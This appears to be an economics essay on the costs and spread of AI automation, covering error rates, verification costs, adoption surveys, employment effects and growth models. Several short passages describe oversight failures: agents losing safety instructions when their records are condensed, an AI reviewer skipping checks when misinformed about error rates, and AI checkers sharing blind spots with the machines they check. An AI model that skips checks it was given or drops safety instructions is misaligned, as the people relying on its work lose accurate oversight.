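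The formula assumes that nobody repairs mistakes. People also make many mistakes in long tasks, but they usually notice and go back to fix them. If a machine with 99% accuracy caught and fixed nine out of ten of its mistakes, it would complete 95% of the 50-step tasks. *SecondChance* (2026) tested how AI agents recover from errors. In runs where open-weight models had help with planning and corrected something, the first correction typically took only one or two more calls to the model. Correction can therefore be cheap, although this figure excludes runs in which the model never corrected anything.

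Dividing a task into parts also helps, and *LEAD* (2026) concludes that long tasks can't be done reliably without it. Suppose someone can tell for certain whether a piece of work is right. If they check only at the end of the 50 steps and start again after a failure, the machine takes about 83 steps on average to get a correct result. If they check after every ten steps and redo only the part that failed, it takes about 55. The extra checks save money if they cost less than the 28 steps they avoid.

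*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, treats the independence of errors as a useful starting assumption that experiments have not confirmed. Long runs tend to go either well or badly wrong, and researchers can't yet reliably predict which. The survey also describes how agents can lose safety instructions when software condenses the record of a long run to save space. For example, the software might drop an instruction never to email clients directly because it hadn't mattered so far.

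Recent models still do worse on longer tasks. *ExeWorldBench* (2026) asks models to write code for 3D worlds in which one event has to cause the next. On one group of tasks, GPT-6 Astra's score for sequences of 13 steps was about a fifth of its score for short ones. The score fell much less when the same model worked through Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding software. An employer should therefore measure the failure rate of the model and its software together, on tasks of the right length, because extrapolating from short tasks could give a rate that is too high or too low.

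### Know-how that nobody has written down

The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". Most people can recognise a friend's face but couldn't write instructions that would let a stranger recognise that friend. This was a serious obstacle when programmers had to give computers explicit rules, and economists used it to explain why so much work had not been automated.

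Machines that learn from examples don't need the rules. Nobody has to define spoiled flour if there are enough pictures of good and bad flour. But somebody must have recorded the examples, and much of what an experienced employee knows about a particular client or an unreliable piece of equipment isn't in any file. Patwardhan and colleagues tested a similar lack of information by cutting their instructions to 42% of the original length, leaving out details such as where to find the data. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context.

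An employer can supply some of this unwritten knowledge by writing it down or giving the machine access to old emails, but both add to the set-up cost. Polanyi's observation that people know more than they can tell also applies to checking the work. If a senior editor can't explain why a page is bad, the firm can't give a lower-paid person or a program a checklist, so the editor has to read every page.

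### Perception and movement

The roboticist Hans Moravec pointed out in the 1980s that some things that are hard for people are easy for computers, and the reverse. It was easier to make a computer play draughts like an adult than to give it a one-year-old's ability to see and move around. He argued that perception and movement had evolved over hundreds of millions of years and abstract reasoning over very little time, so people underestimate how difficult the older skills are.

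Perception has since become much cheaper. Svanberg and colleagues estimated that a chip that rented for 34 cents an hour could classify almost 14,000 images a second. Robots are getting better at movement too, though they are still slow.

Robots also have a cost that software doesn't, since each one needs its own motors and joints. A robot that cost $100,000, lasted five years and worked 4,000 hours a year would cost $5 an hour, before repairs or supervision. If it worked at a quarter of a person's speed, it would cost $20 for each hour of human work it replaced. A small building firm that could use it for only 1,000 hours a year would pay $80 for the same work. A warehouse that runs day and night could therefore find a robot worthwhile years before the building firm does, even if both have the same kind of boxes to move.

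### Jobs that are hard to take apart

The cost rule assumes that an employer can separate a task from the rest of a job and hand it to a machine. In the bakery, the baker probably notices the state of the flour while picking it up, so a camera would save hardly any time. Even if it saved 6% of everyone's time, the bakery would need 4.7 bakers instead of five, and it would save on wages only if somebody wanted shorter hours.

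Handing work over also takes time. Suppose a nurse needs six minutes to write a note about a patient. If it takes four minutes to tell a machine what happened and three to read what it wrote, the nurse loses a minute each time, even if the note is perfect.

These problems are smaller if the employer changes the whole process. With the patient's permission, the machine could listen to the conversation, so nobody has to repeat it. A flour mill could test each batch once for hundreds of bakeries. Factories went through something similar with electricity. Many first replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor, and gained much more later, when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building around the work. Svanberg and colleagues mention electricity as an example of the long-run changes their model leaves out.

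Redesigning the work is expensive, and that expense belongs in the set-up cost. It is easier to justify when a machine can do many of the tasks in a job, because the employer has fewer handovers between machine and worker to pay for. Automating one more task can therefore be worth more than the wages for that task.

### A model in which checking is the scarce input

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* makes checking the main limit on what machines can contribute. Its simplest version uses two costs:

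cost to automate = difficulty of the task ÷ compute

cost to verify = expert's wage × delay before the result is known ÷ expert's experience

The delay before the outcome is clear ranges from milliseconds for some programming errors to years for an investment in a new company. In the model, this delay is a cost because somebody remains responsible for the work until then. A firm automates a task if automating it costs less than the wage, and can afford to check the work if verifying it costs no more than a fixed budget. These two conditions divide work into four zones, shown here with illustrative examples.

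| | Affordable to check | Too expensive to check |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | Safe Industrial Zone (a routine contract) | Runaway Risk Zone (a ten-year business plan) |
| **Expensive to automate** | Human Artisan Zone (mending a leaking tap) | Pure Tacit Zone (bringing up a child) |

More compute lets machines do more tasks cheaply, but it doesn't make those tasks easier to check. Suppose there are 100 equally valuable tasks, machines can cheaply do 40 of them, and people can afford to check half of any group. Machines can then do 20 tasks that are safe to hand over because people can check the results, and 20 that are risky because they can't. In this model, doubling the compute doubles the number of tasks machines can do, so both groups grow to 40.

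Firms may still use machines in the risky zone, because the cost of errors often falls on someone else. In the $61 example, $50 was for checking. A firm that skips the check and leaves its customers to deal with the errors pays only $5.

In the model, checking also becomes more expensive, because people learn to check by doing routine work, the work machines take over first. In the long run, experience is proportional to the time people spend on routine work and deliberate practice. If routine work falls by half and nobody replaces it with practice, experience eventually halves and the cost to verify doubles. Law firms might avoid this by having trainees draft contracts that a machine could draft, but each firm would be paying to train people its rivals could hire.

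### Whether machines can do the checking

Human checkers are scarce partly by definition. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* counts any check that a firm can reduce to a measurement, such as an automatic test of a program, as ordinary work that machines can do, and treats only the remaining checks as human checking. Examples of automated checking therefore can't refute the model, and it is more useful to ask how much checking is left for humans.

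In some fields, automated checks miss very little. A proof-checking program can confirm every step of a mathematical proof, although a person still has to make sure that it proves the intended statement. Software tests are less complete. *What Should a Software Team Spend on Agents?* (2026) cites research in which existing tests missed 46% of the small faults planted in well-tested programs.

For work without such tests, a firm can ask one AI to check another. Patwardhan and colleagues trained an automated grader that agreed with human experts 66% of the time, nearly as often as the experts agreed with one another (71%). Lijo had an AI reviewer check drafts containing figures from company filings. The reviewer let no wrong figures through when it was given the true error rate. When it was told that errors were ten times rarer than they were, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures, and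 22.5% of the drafts went out with a mistake. The reviewer could find the errors but skipped the checks, so a firm can fix this by requiring it to check every figure.

Blind spots that a machine shares with its checker are harder to fix. Suppose a machine makes an error in 10% of tasks, and an AI checker that costs $2 per task catches 90% of those errors. A worker then redoes 9% of the tasks at $60 each. With $5 to run the machine, the total is $12.40 per task, plus the damage from the 1% of tasks with missed errors. This is cheaper than having the worker do every task as long as a missed error costs less than $4,760. But if the checker has much the same training as the machine and catches only 60% of the errors, that limit falls to $1,235. Adding more checkers of the same kind would hardly help, because they would miss the same errors. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* warns about this, and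 adds that the firm may not notice, because its records will show that every task passed a check.

The model's formula for verification also leaves out how reliable the machine is. Lijo calculates how long a sensible person should spend checking a draft if an error typically takes five minutes to find, ten to repair and 600 to deal with if missed. The answer is about 12 minutes when 10% of drafts contain an error, less than a minute at 1%, and no time at all below about 0.85%. Better machines can therefore greatly reduce the need for human checkers, even if machines never do any of the checking. But until the error rate falls below 0.85%, the final work gets no more accurate, because people respond to a better machine by checking less.

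Someone has to confirm that the error rate is that low, which by Lijo's calculation takes 352 drafts in a row without an error. At $50 each, checking them would cost $17,600, or $1.76 a draft if the firm goes on to produce 10,000. Like the engineering in the study of computer vision, this is a set-up cost that large firms can spread over more work than small ones can. The firm would have to repeat the checks whenever the model or the kind of work changed.

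Having an AI check the work helps little when the result takes years to appear. An AI can check a ten-year business plan for arithmetic mistakes, but more compute can't shorten the wait to see whether the plan works. The extension of the model that lets AI do the checking ignores this delay and makes the cost depend only on compute. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) notes that people may discover errors long after marking a task complete, and that responsibility passes back up the chain to whoever delegated the work. A building firm that accepts an AI's structural calculations still has to pay if the roof collapses, so its insurer may insist that an engineer sign off on the calculations, however good the machine is.

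## Tracking how automation spreads across sectors

Automation reaches some kinds of work years before others because the costs of setting up a machine and checking its work vary so much between tasks. It usually starts where the work is already digital, mistakes are easy to catch, and people are expensive. Programming fits this description well, because a model can read the code, tests find many faults within seconds, and programmers earn high salaries. Looking after toddlers in a nursery doesn't, because the work is physical, mistakes are harder to catch, and staff are paid little.

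Automation then moves into other work as firms reorganise. In the contract economy, people still draft the unusual contracts because checking a machine's draft against what the two sides agreed takes a day and a half. If negotiators recorded each agreed term in a shared file, checking might take only half a day. This would cut the cost of the machine's draft from $500 to $300, below the $400 a human drafter costs, without any improvement in the machine.

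Reorganising costs money before it saves any. One of the ten contract firms spends $1 million a year on 1,000 contracts. Suppose it saves $50,000 a year by automating its routine drafting, but spends $100,000 of staff time that year setting up the shared file. Its costs rise to $1.05 million for the same 1,000 contracts, so its measured productivity falls by 5%. The next year the machine drafts everything, costs drop to $900,000, and productivity is 11% higher than at the start.

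Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson describe the same pattern for whole economies in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021). Firms that adopt a major technology spend heavily on training and new procedures, but statisticians count little of this as investment. Measured productivity is therefore too low while firms reorganise and too high later, when they benefit from the changes. After correcting for this kind of spending related to computers and software, the three economists estimate that American total factor productivity was 15.9% above the official level at the end of 2017.

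### How long earlier technologies took

The economist Paul David made electricity the standard example of slow adoption in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Thomas Edison opened a power station in New York in 1882, but by 1900 electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power that drove machinery in American factories. By the early 1920s, about 40 years after the station opened, they supplied just over half, and manufacturing productivity began to grow much faster. Many factory owners had put off the factory redesign that brought the largest gains because they did not want to scrap steam plants that still worked.

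Computers were somewhat quicker. Intel sold the first commercial microprocessor in 1971, and American productivity growth picked up around 1995. The shift out of farming took far longer. AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* (2026) notes that 80–90% of American workers farmed in the 18th century and less than 2% do today.

AI could spread faster than any of these earlier technologies, since a firm can buy it over its existing internet connection and use it to help rewrite software and procedures. In a 2025 report, Anthropic found that AI use was concentrated in a few places and tasks, as is usual early in a technology's spread, but that the pattern was unfolding on a shorter timescale. Some delays have little to do with the technology, though, so better models do not shorten them. For example, a hospital may have to renegotiate contracts with staff and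 insurers before it can change who does what.

### How many firms use AI

Every two weeks the US Census Bureau asks a sample of businesses whether they have used AI in the previous two weeks. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that 3.7% said yes in September 2023 and about 10% by late 2025. The Bureau then broadened the question from producing goods and services to any business function, and the share jumped to about 17%. That jump came mostly from the new wording, so the two series are not directly comparable. Under the broader question, the share rose from 17.3% in early November 2025 to 24.6% in the two weeks to October 4, 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*.

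Other estimates are much higher, largely because they measure different things. Most American firms are tiny, and large ones use AI more. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, charted the Bureau's figures by firm size and found that 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census working paper, reports that 18% of firms used AI in the winter of 2025–26, or 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees. Employees also use AI in ways their managers may not know about. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, cites a survey of individuals in which about 41% used generative AI for work in November 2025.

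Estimates of adoption also depend on which firms are sampled. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses were paying for AI by September 2026, but that figure seems to come from Ramp, a company credit card issuer that has data only on its own customers' purchases. In *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69% of their firms used AI, though the executives themselves used it for an average of only an hour and a half a week.

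The Census series is the best of these for judging speed because the Bureau repeats the same question so often. New technologies tend to spread along an S-shaped curve, on which the odds of use (the share of firms using the technology divided by the share not using it) grow by a constant percentage each year. Under the new wording, the odds for AI rose from 0.21 to 0.33 in under eleven months, a rate of about two thirds a year. Under the old wording they had been rising by about 70% a year, so there is no sign yet of acceleration. If the odds keep growing by two thirds a year, half of American firms will be using AI by late 2028 and nine tenths by spring 2033.

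A forecast like this is easy to misread because the Bureau counts a firm as a user even if one employee only asked a chatbot to reword a letter. David's figures for electricity measured the share of factory power that came from motors. The equivalent for AI would be the share of work that machines do, which is certainly far lower than 24.6%.

### What kind of work they use it for

The sectors that use AI most are information, professional services, education and finance, while farming, transport and construction lag, according to the North Carolina Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence*. AI use in health care is slightly above average at 27.6%.

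Records of what people ask AI to do show a stronger concentration. Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, found in its June 2026 edition that computer and mathematical occupations accounted for roughly 30% of use but only 4% of American employment (Anthropic, 2026). Transport, food service and construction were under-represented. Claude is especially popular with programmers, so use across all AI products is probably less concentrated.

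In *Where can AI be used?*, Cai, YeckehZaare and colleagues (2026) broke the US Labor Department's list of tasks into about 16,000 basic activities and sorted 13,275 AI applications and 20.8 million robots by the activities they help with. By their estimate, 72% of the market value of all these systems is in work with information and 12% is in physical work. Activities that involve interacting with others account for 48%, but this overlaps with both categories. Answering a question, for example, is both interaction and work with information. About 1.6% of activities account for over 60% of the value.

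These percentages describe what customers have bought, so they are a reasonable guide to where AI pays now. Physical work may not stay at 12%, because a successful general-purpose robot could change the figure quickly. The price of a robot is also a poor measure of how much work it does.

It also matters whether people hand a task over or work through it with the machine. Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026) reports that people worked through tasks with Claude in 52% of the work on its website, down from 57% a year earlier. Businesses that connect Claude to their own software delegate much more, with 77% of their use following patterns of automation, according to Claims Journal (2025). How much people delegate also depends on the product, even when the task is the same. Anthropic found that people who wrote a blog post in ordinary chat typically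 went back and forth with Claude 13 times, while those using its coding tool typically gave one instruction.

### Software, call centres, building sites and roads

Software firms have gone furthest with automation, and Anthropic has published unusually detailed records of its own staff. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon et al., 2026) found that by August 2026 AI agents logged six hours of work for every hour an employee worked. An agent's hour is not equivalent to a person's, but output per employee also rose. *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that software engineers were submitting five times as many code changes as six months earlier.

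The agents spent 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions waiting for people to respond, and the median employee spent 20% more time in meetings than a year before. Anthropic kept growing, to more than 3,500 employees, but the junior share of its technical hires fell from 27% to 9%. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says AI Agents Cut Its Entry-Level Hiring* (2026) reports that outside researchers questioned the motives behind the study when speaking to the Guardian, because Anthropic was about to sell shares and benefits if investors think its product can do this much. Even if every number is right, the results may not apply elsewhere, because few companies have staff so keen on AI or so much free access to it.

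Call centres were an obvious next candidate for automation, because the conversations are already digital and many follow a script. *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (Revelio Labs, October 2026) put employment 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the rise of chatbots. But The Straits Times reported in *AI was supposed to kill this industry. So why is it still growing?* (November 2026) that the Philippine industry added about 60,000 workers in 2025. Both reports can be right, because a company cutting costs may automate the simple calls and move the difficult ones from Ohio to Manila. The Philippine figure comes from the industry's own association and also includes firms that do other kinds of office work.

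AI has so far created more construction work than it has removed. Goldman Sachs estimates that construction jobs tied to data centres are 319,000 above trend, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). These jobs depend on technology companies' spending, so they could disappear quickly if investors lost confidence. They are also little help to call-centre workers who cannot move or retrain as electricians.

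Driverless cars are the best test of how AI spreads in physical work, because they have been on public roads for years. In 2009 Google started the project that became Waymo, which opened fully driverless rides to the public in Phoenix in 2020. Waymo now gives more than half a million rides a week, compared with well over 200 million a week worldwide for Uber.

Physical automation may spread slowly even after machines outperform people on average. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026) describes a Waymo analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, in which its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Yet on November 11, 2026, California barred the cars from freeways after several drove into a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo then stopped freeway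 rides across the country. A drafting program can be updated overnight, and a lawyer can catch its rare mistakes, but a car has to handle rare cases correctly while it is moving.

### What has happened to jobs

The best-known evidence that AI is already reducing employment comes from Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen's *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (August 2026 version). They used records from ADP, which runs payrolls for American companies, covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month. They sorted occupations into five groups by exposure to AI and tracked employment in each group by age.

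Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22–25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and rose by about 10% in the other three. If the exposed occupations had kept pace with the others, they would have had 110 young workers for every 100 at the start instead of 89. That is a shortfall of 19%, up from 15% a year earlier. Older workers showed no comparable gap.

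The gap in young people's employment came from reduced hiring, not more dismissals. Separations fell at least as much in exposed occupations as elsewhere. The gap was largest where people use AI to do tasks for them rather than to help with them, as one would expect if AI were the cause.

Brynjolfsson and his co-authors do not claim to have proved that AI is the cause. Exposed jobs tend to require degrees, and when they compared occupations with similar levels of education, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations shrank from about 18 percentage points to 9. Employment trends for young workers in exposed jobs also differed around the pandemic, before ChatGPT. In *No Widespread Displacement* (2026), a summary of the study, they add that the gap is smaller in national surveys than in ADP's records.

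In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 people at 7,000 Danish workplaces to find out which workers and employers had adopted AI. The survey covered 11 occupations exposed to AI, including accountants, journalists and software developers. They linked the answers to official records of pay and hours, and compared how earnings changed for people who used chatbots and for similar people who did not. By December 2024 the average difference was close to zero, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out an effect larger than 2% in either direction.

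Chatbots had still changed how people worked. Among chatbot users, 85% put the time they saved into other tasks, and in workplaces that promoted AI, about 17% had taken on new tasks, such as checking the chatbot's output. Employment of young people in exposed occupations fell in Denmark too, but it fell no more at firms that had adopted chatbots than at firms that had not. This is the best reason to doubt that AI caused the early part of the American decline.

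*The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), an investment firm's study of 321 occupations up to 2025, also detected no effect on employment. It did not separate workers by age, so it could easily have missed a decline confined to the youngest.

Most firms report no effect from AI so far. When the Census Bureau asked businesses in the winter of 2025–26 how AI had affected their total employment over six months, 2.3% reported an increase, 2.0% a decrease, and 95.7% no effect. Nine in ten executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey saw no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. The executives expected AI to cut employment by 0.7% and raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years.

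National employment figures are hard to connect to AI. US unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, although payrolls fell by 6,000, according to *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (HRD America, December 2026). Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 layoffs that companies blamed on AI between May 2023 and October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month, compared with roughly 1.7 million layoffs and discharges nationwide in an ordinary month. Because the count relies on the reasons companies give, it includes layoffs for which AI was only an excuse and misses those where the company chose not to mention AI.

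### How these findings fit together

A 19% shortfall is compatible with low unemployment because it involves few jobs. People aged 22–25 make up less than 10% of the workers in ADP's sample, and 57% of them were in the exposed occupations. A gap of 21 percentage points for that group comes to at most 1.2% of all jobs in the sample (0.21 × 0.57 × 0.10), spread over more than three and a half years. Many of the people affected will also have found other work or stayed in education.

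Reduced hiring is much harder to see than layoffs. In Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), people at 58 companies that use Claude described few layoffs but a good deal less hiring. Two thirds of the companies were hiring less because of AI, and only two described somebody losing a job because the company had eliminated the position, according to Neely's *AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan* (2026). One company cut the number of document reviewers it planned to hire by more than 90%. If that company is still growing, it could truthfully tell the Census Bureau that its total employment has not fallen.

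These companies are customers of the firm that interviewed them, and they use AI far more than most. Three quarters of American businesses still report not using AI. Even if every business that reported a decrease to the Census Bureau used AI, those businesses would make up only about one in nine AI users.

Job losses can also occur at a firm other than the one that adopts AI. Huxiu's *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录* (2026), a Chinese account of the same interviews, reports that nine companies had cut back on outsourced software development, customer service or legal work. A comparison of adopters with non-adopters would miss these losses, or even record them among the non-adopters. It would also miss a firm that stops hiring because it expects AI to do the work soon.

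The Danish data also end in December 2024, before agents that can work alone for hours were widely used, and the American gap has grown since. AI seems to have had little effect on employment in its first two years, and has probably begun to reduce hiring of young people in some office jobs. Nobody yet knows how much of the 19% is due to AI.

### Signs that the spread is speeding up

Firms' plans give some warning of how AI use will spread. At the start of 2025, about 9% of firms planned to use AI within six months, and about the same share were using it by the end of June (Federal Reserve, 2026). In 2023, firms expected AI use to grow by more than a quarter in six months, but it grew by 14%, according to TechInformed. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard* updates the ADP results for young workers.

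The thresholds in the last column of the table are rough judgments.

| What to watch | Recent figure | A sign of faster spread |
|---|---|---|
| Share of US firms using AI | 24.6%, on course for about 35% by autumn 2027 | 40% or more by then |
| Firms' plans for the next six months | 20–23% expected to use AI when 17–20% did (Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026)) | Plans ten points or more above current use |
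| Work on Claude's website that people do jointly with it | 52% | Under 40% |
| Executives who see no effect on jobs or productivity | Nine in ten | Under three quarters |
| Gap in exposed occupations | 19% at ages 22–25, none for experienced workers | A similar gap for people in their thirties, or more dismissals |
| Waymo rides | Half a million a week, none on freeways | Several million a week, including freeways |

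A change in one row could have many causes. A recession would reduce hiring of young people even without AI, and a price cut could lead many firms to buy AI they hardly use. Several rows changing together would be much harder to explain without the spread of automation. The fourth row probably deserves the most weight because it measures results, and a firm can adopt AI without getting anything from it.

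### Forecasts of full automation

Forecasts of when machines will do all work differ by decades, partly because people are forecasting different things. Anthropic's Dario Amodei predicted in 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within one to five years and push unemployment to 10–20%. That would be a severe shock, but far short of full automation. Unemployment has not moved toward that range so far, though his forecast runs until 2030.

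In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel says he expects AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier that year he had thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away, but he changed his mind, largely because of AI's rapid progress in mathematics. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a discussion Patel published the same month, Ege Erdil said his median date for full automation was 2040. He also gave about a 20% chance that AI would rapidly improve itself and surpass every human expert before 2029. Erdil co-founded Mechanize, so he has no obvious reason to choose a late date.

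The largest survey of AI researchers is *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), by Katja Grace and colleagues, who questioned 2,778 people in late 2023. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When the question was about every *occupation*, the date was 2116. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the two dates should be close. The 69-year gap suggests that many respondents had not thought hard about at least one of the questions. Their answers also predate most of the progress that changed Patel's mind.

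According to a more sceptical article published by AI Frontiers in March 2026, full automation requires machines that excel at all physical and mental work, and customers who want machines to serve them in virtually everything. The article doesn't predict when this will happen. Mathematics is weak evidence about either condition, because proofs involve no physical work and people don't mind who wrote them, whereas a patient may care a great deal whether a human or a machine gives an injection.

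The survey's questions were about when automation would be feasible, and Patel's date is for what AI will be able to do, so neither is a forecast of when firms will have handed the work over. If AI matched every expert in 2030 and then spread over 20 years at the pace electric motors did between 1900 and the early 1920s, machines would be doing about half of the work by 2050.

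## Calculating the effect on economic growth

Machines that did half of all work would make the world richer, but economists disagree about how much. Some expect AI to add less than a tenth of a percentage point to annual productivity growth. In other models, growth accelerates without limit within a few decades. Nearly all of these models divide work into tasks, some of which machines take over, so comparing the models can show which assumptions produce the different answers.

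### Cost saving times share of the economy

The simplest method comes from the economist Charles Hulten, who proved in 1978 that for a small improvement in an efficient economy,

gain in TFP = fall in a task's cost × the task's share of the economy

In the contract economy, drafting makes up 40% of costs. If a machine cut the cost of drafting by 5%, the theorem would give a TFP gain of 2%, close to the exact gain of 2.04%. The theorem is less accurate for larger savings. The drafting machine halves the cost of drafting, so the theorem gives a gain of 20% instead of the true 25%.

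Acemoglu used this method in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) to estimate what AI would add over ten years. He took about 20% of work, weighted by pay, to be exposed to AI. He assumed that 23% of that would be worth automating, a figure from Svanberg and colleagues' study of computer vision. Early experiments with chatbots suggested an average saving of 27% on labour, which accounts for a little over half the cost of these tasks. Multiplying the four numbers gives

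0.199 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 = 0.0066

or 0.66% over ten years, less than 0.07 points a year. Acemoglu thought even this might be too high, because the experiments had tested AI on fairly easy tasks. But the 23% is probably too low for today's general models, which cost much less to set up.

In a 2024 reply, Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of these inputs and calculated a gain of 0.7 points a year, according to Jones and Tonetti. A gain of that size doesn't require extreme assumptions. For example, if 60% of work is exposed, 55% of that is worth automating, and the saving on labour is 40%, the gain is 7.1% over ten years, or about 0.7 points a year. No input is much more than three times Acemoglu's, but the result is over ten times as large because the differences multiply.

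Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) apply the theorem to 2030 in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a paper they wrote for Anthropic's own institute. They multiply labour's 60% share of income by the share of work that AI affects, the share of that work people actually do with AI, and the saving. The table compares their three scenarios with an economy without AI, using their exact results, which differ slightly from the theorem's.

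| Scenario for 2030 | Work AI affects | Share of it done with AI | Cost saving | TFP | GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 20% | 20% | 26% | +0.7% | +1.6% |
| Substantial | 30% | 40% | 36% | +3.1% | +8.3% |
| Extreme | 50% | 60% | 55% | +13.4% | +32.4% |

GDP rises by more than TFP because higher returns attract investment. In the extreme scenario, the economy has 56% more capital than it would without AI, and GDP is growing by 15.4% a year.

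Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios, but their starting point gives some idea of how far away each one is. They estimate that in mid-2026 AI affected 14% of work and people used it for a tenth of that, or 1.4% of all work. That share would have to reach 4% by 2030 in the modest scenario and 30% in the extreme one, which is about twenty times the 2026 figure in three and a half years.

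### When a task becomes free

Hulten's theorem becomes unreliable for large savings because a task's share of the economy changes as its price falls. It helps to look at the extreme case, in which machines make some tasks free and unlimited. If those tasks originally earned a share *s* of income, and machines multiply their output by *d*, the production function used earlier for drafting becomes

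output, as a multiple of today's = (s × d^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − s))^(σ/(σ−1))

When σ is below one, the exponent on *d* is negative, so the first term shrinks towards zero as *d* grows. At σ = 0.5 the exponent is −1, and a millionfold increase in drafts reduces the first term from 0.4 to 0.0000004. With unlimited output of the free tasks, only the other tasks matter:

output, as a multiple of today's = (1 − s)^(σ/(σ−1))

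Jones and Tonetti apply this to software, which accounts for about 2% of American GDP. Even infinitely productive software would raise GDP by only about 2% if σ is 0.5.

The formula assumes that the people and machines who used to do the free tasks now do nothing. If they can do the remaining tasks equally well, those tasks get 1 ÷ (1 − s) times as much labour and capital as before, and output is higher by the same factor again:

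output, as a multiple of today's = (1 − s)^(−1/(1−σ))

In the table, the numbers in brackets include this reallocation.

| Share of income from free tasks | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.01 (1.03) | 1.02 (1.04) | 1.08 (1.11) |
| 33% | 1.19 (1.78) | 1.50 (2.25) | 5.06 (7.59) |
| 50% | 1.35 (2.69) | 2.00 (4.00) | 16 (32) |

Moving the freed workers to other tasks matters most when σ is low. Jones and Tonetti calculate that making all "cognitive" work free, meaning anything a remote worker could do at a computer, would raise output by only about 18% at σ = 0.3, even though this work is half of all labour and a third of GDP. But their calculation leaves the former office workers idle. If those workers doubled the labour available for the remaining human tasks, while existing machines kept doing what they do now, output would rise by 48%. That is an upper estimate for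 the first few years, since most accountants can't quickly become nurses or electricians.

Conversable Economist (2026), a blog by the managing editor of the journal that published one of Jones's articles, gives another of these results. In the article, replacing all cognitive labour, which now counts as half of the economy's inputs, raises GDP by 19%. The first formula gives the same figure if σ is 0.2.

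Economists use very different values of σ. Acemoglu and Restrepo's baseline is 0.8, Korinek and colleagues assume 0.5, and Jones and Tonetti assume 0.3. If half the economy became free and no workers moved to the other half, output would rise by about a third with a σ of 0.3, and to 16 times its original level with a σ of 0.8.

Jones and Tonetti base their choice of σ on studies of how easily capital replaces labour. A review of many such studies found an average elasticity of 0.3, and other recent estimates range from 0.4 to 0.7. Jones and Tonetti treat these estimates as upper limits for σ, because part of the measured flexibility comes from firms changing which tasks they automate. The falling share of income that goes to computers also suggests a value below one. But people find more ways around a scarce task when they have more time, so an elasticity estimated over a few years may be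 too low for a forecast covering several decades.

### How much past growth came from automation

Jones and Tonetti use American data since 1950 to try to infer how fast machines improve, instead of assuming a rate. Their paper is preliminary, and the figures here come from the March 2026 version.

The switch from people to machines adds almost nothing to productivity on the day it happens. A contract firm that pays its drafters $400,000 a year will buy a drafting machine as soon as it costs $399,000, and saves only $1,000. The larger gain comes later, if the machine gets cheaper every year and the drafters would not have got any faster. Jones and Tonetti therefore write

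TFP growth = baseline growth + capital's share of income × (improvement of machines − improvement of people)

Baseline growth covers people getting better at their tasks and everything else unrelated to automation. For American private business between 1950 and 2023, the equation gives TFP growth of −0.1 + 0.35 × 3.6 = 1.2% a year. Machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did, and that difference accounted for almost all TFP growth.

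To get these numbers, Jones and Tonetti needed to know how many tasks machines had taken over, which no official statistic measures. They asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list at least 100 essential tasks for an industry and estimate how far each had been automated at various dates. The average estimate for private business rose from 33% in 1950 to 81% in 2023. In a typical year, machines took over about 1.7% of the tasks that people still did.

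Jones and Tonetti then calculate that at least 87% of TFP growth would have been lost if machines had kept improving after 1950 but had never taken over another task. The machines would have become so good at their old tasks that those tasks cost almost nothing, and capital's share of income would have fallen close to zero. Further improvements would then have made little difference, because people would still have done the other two thirds of tasks.

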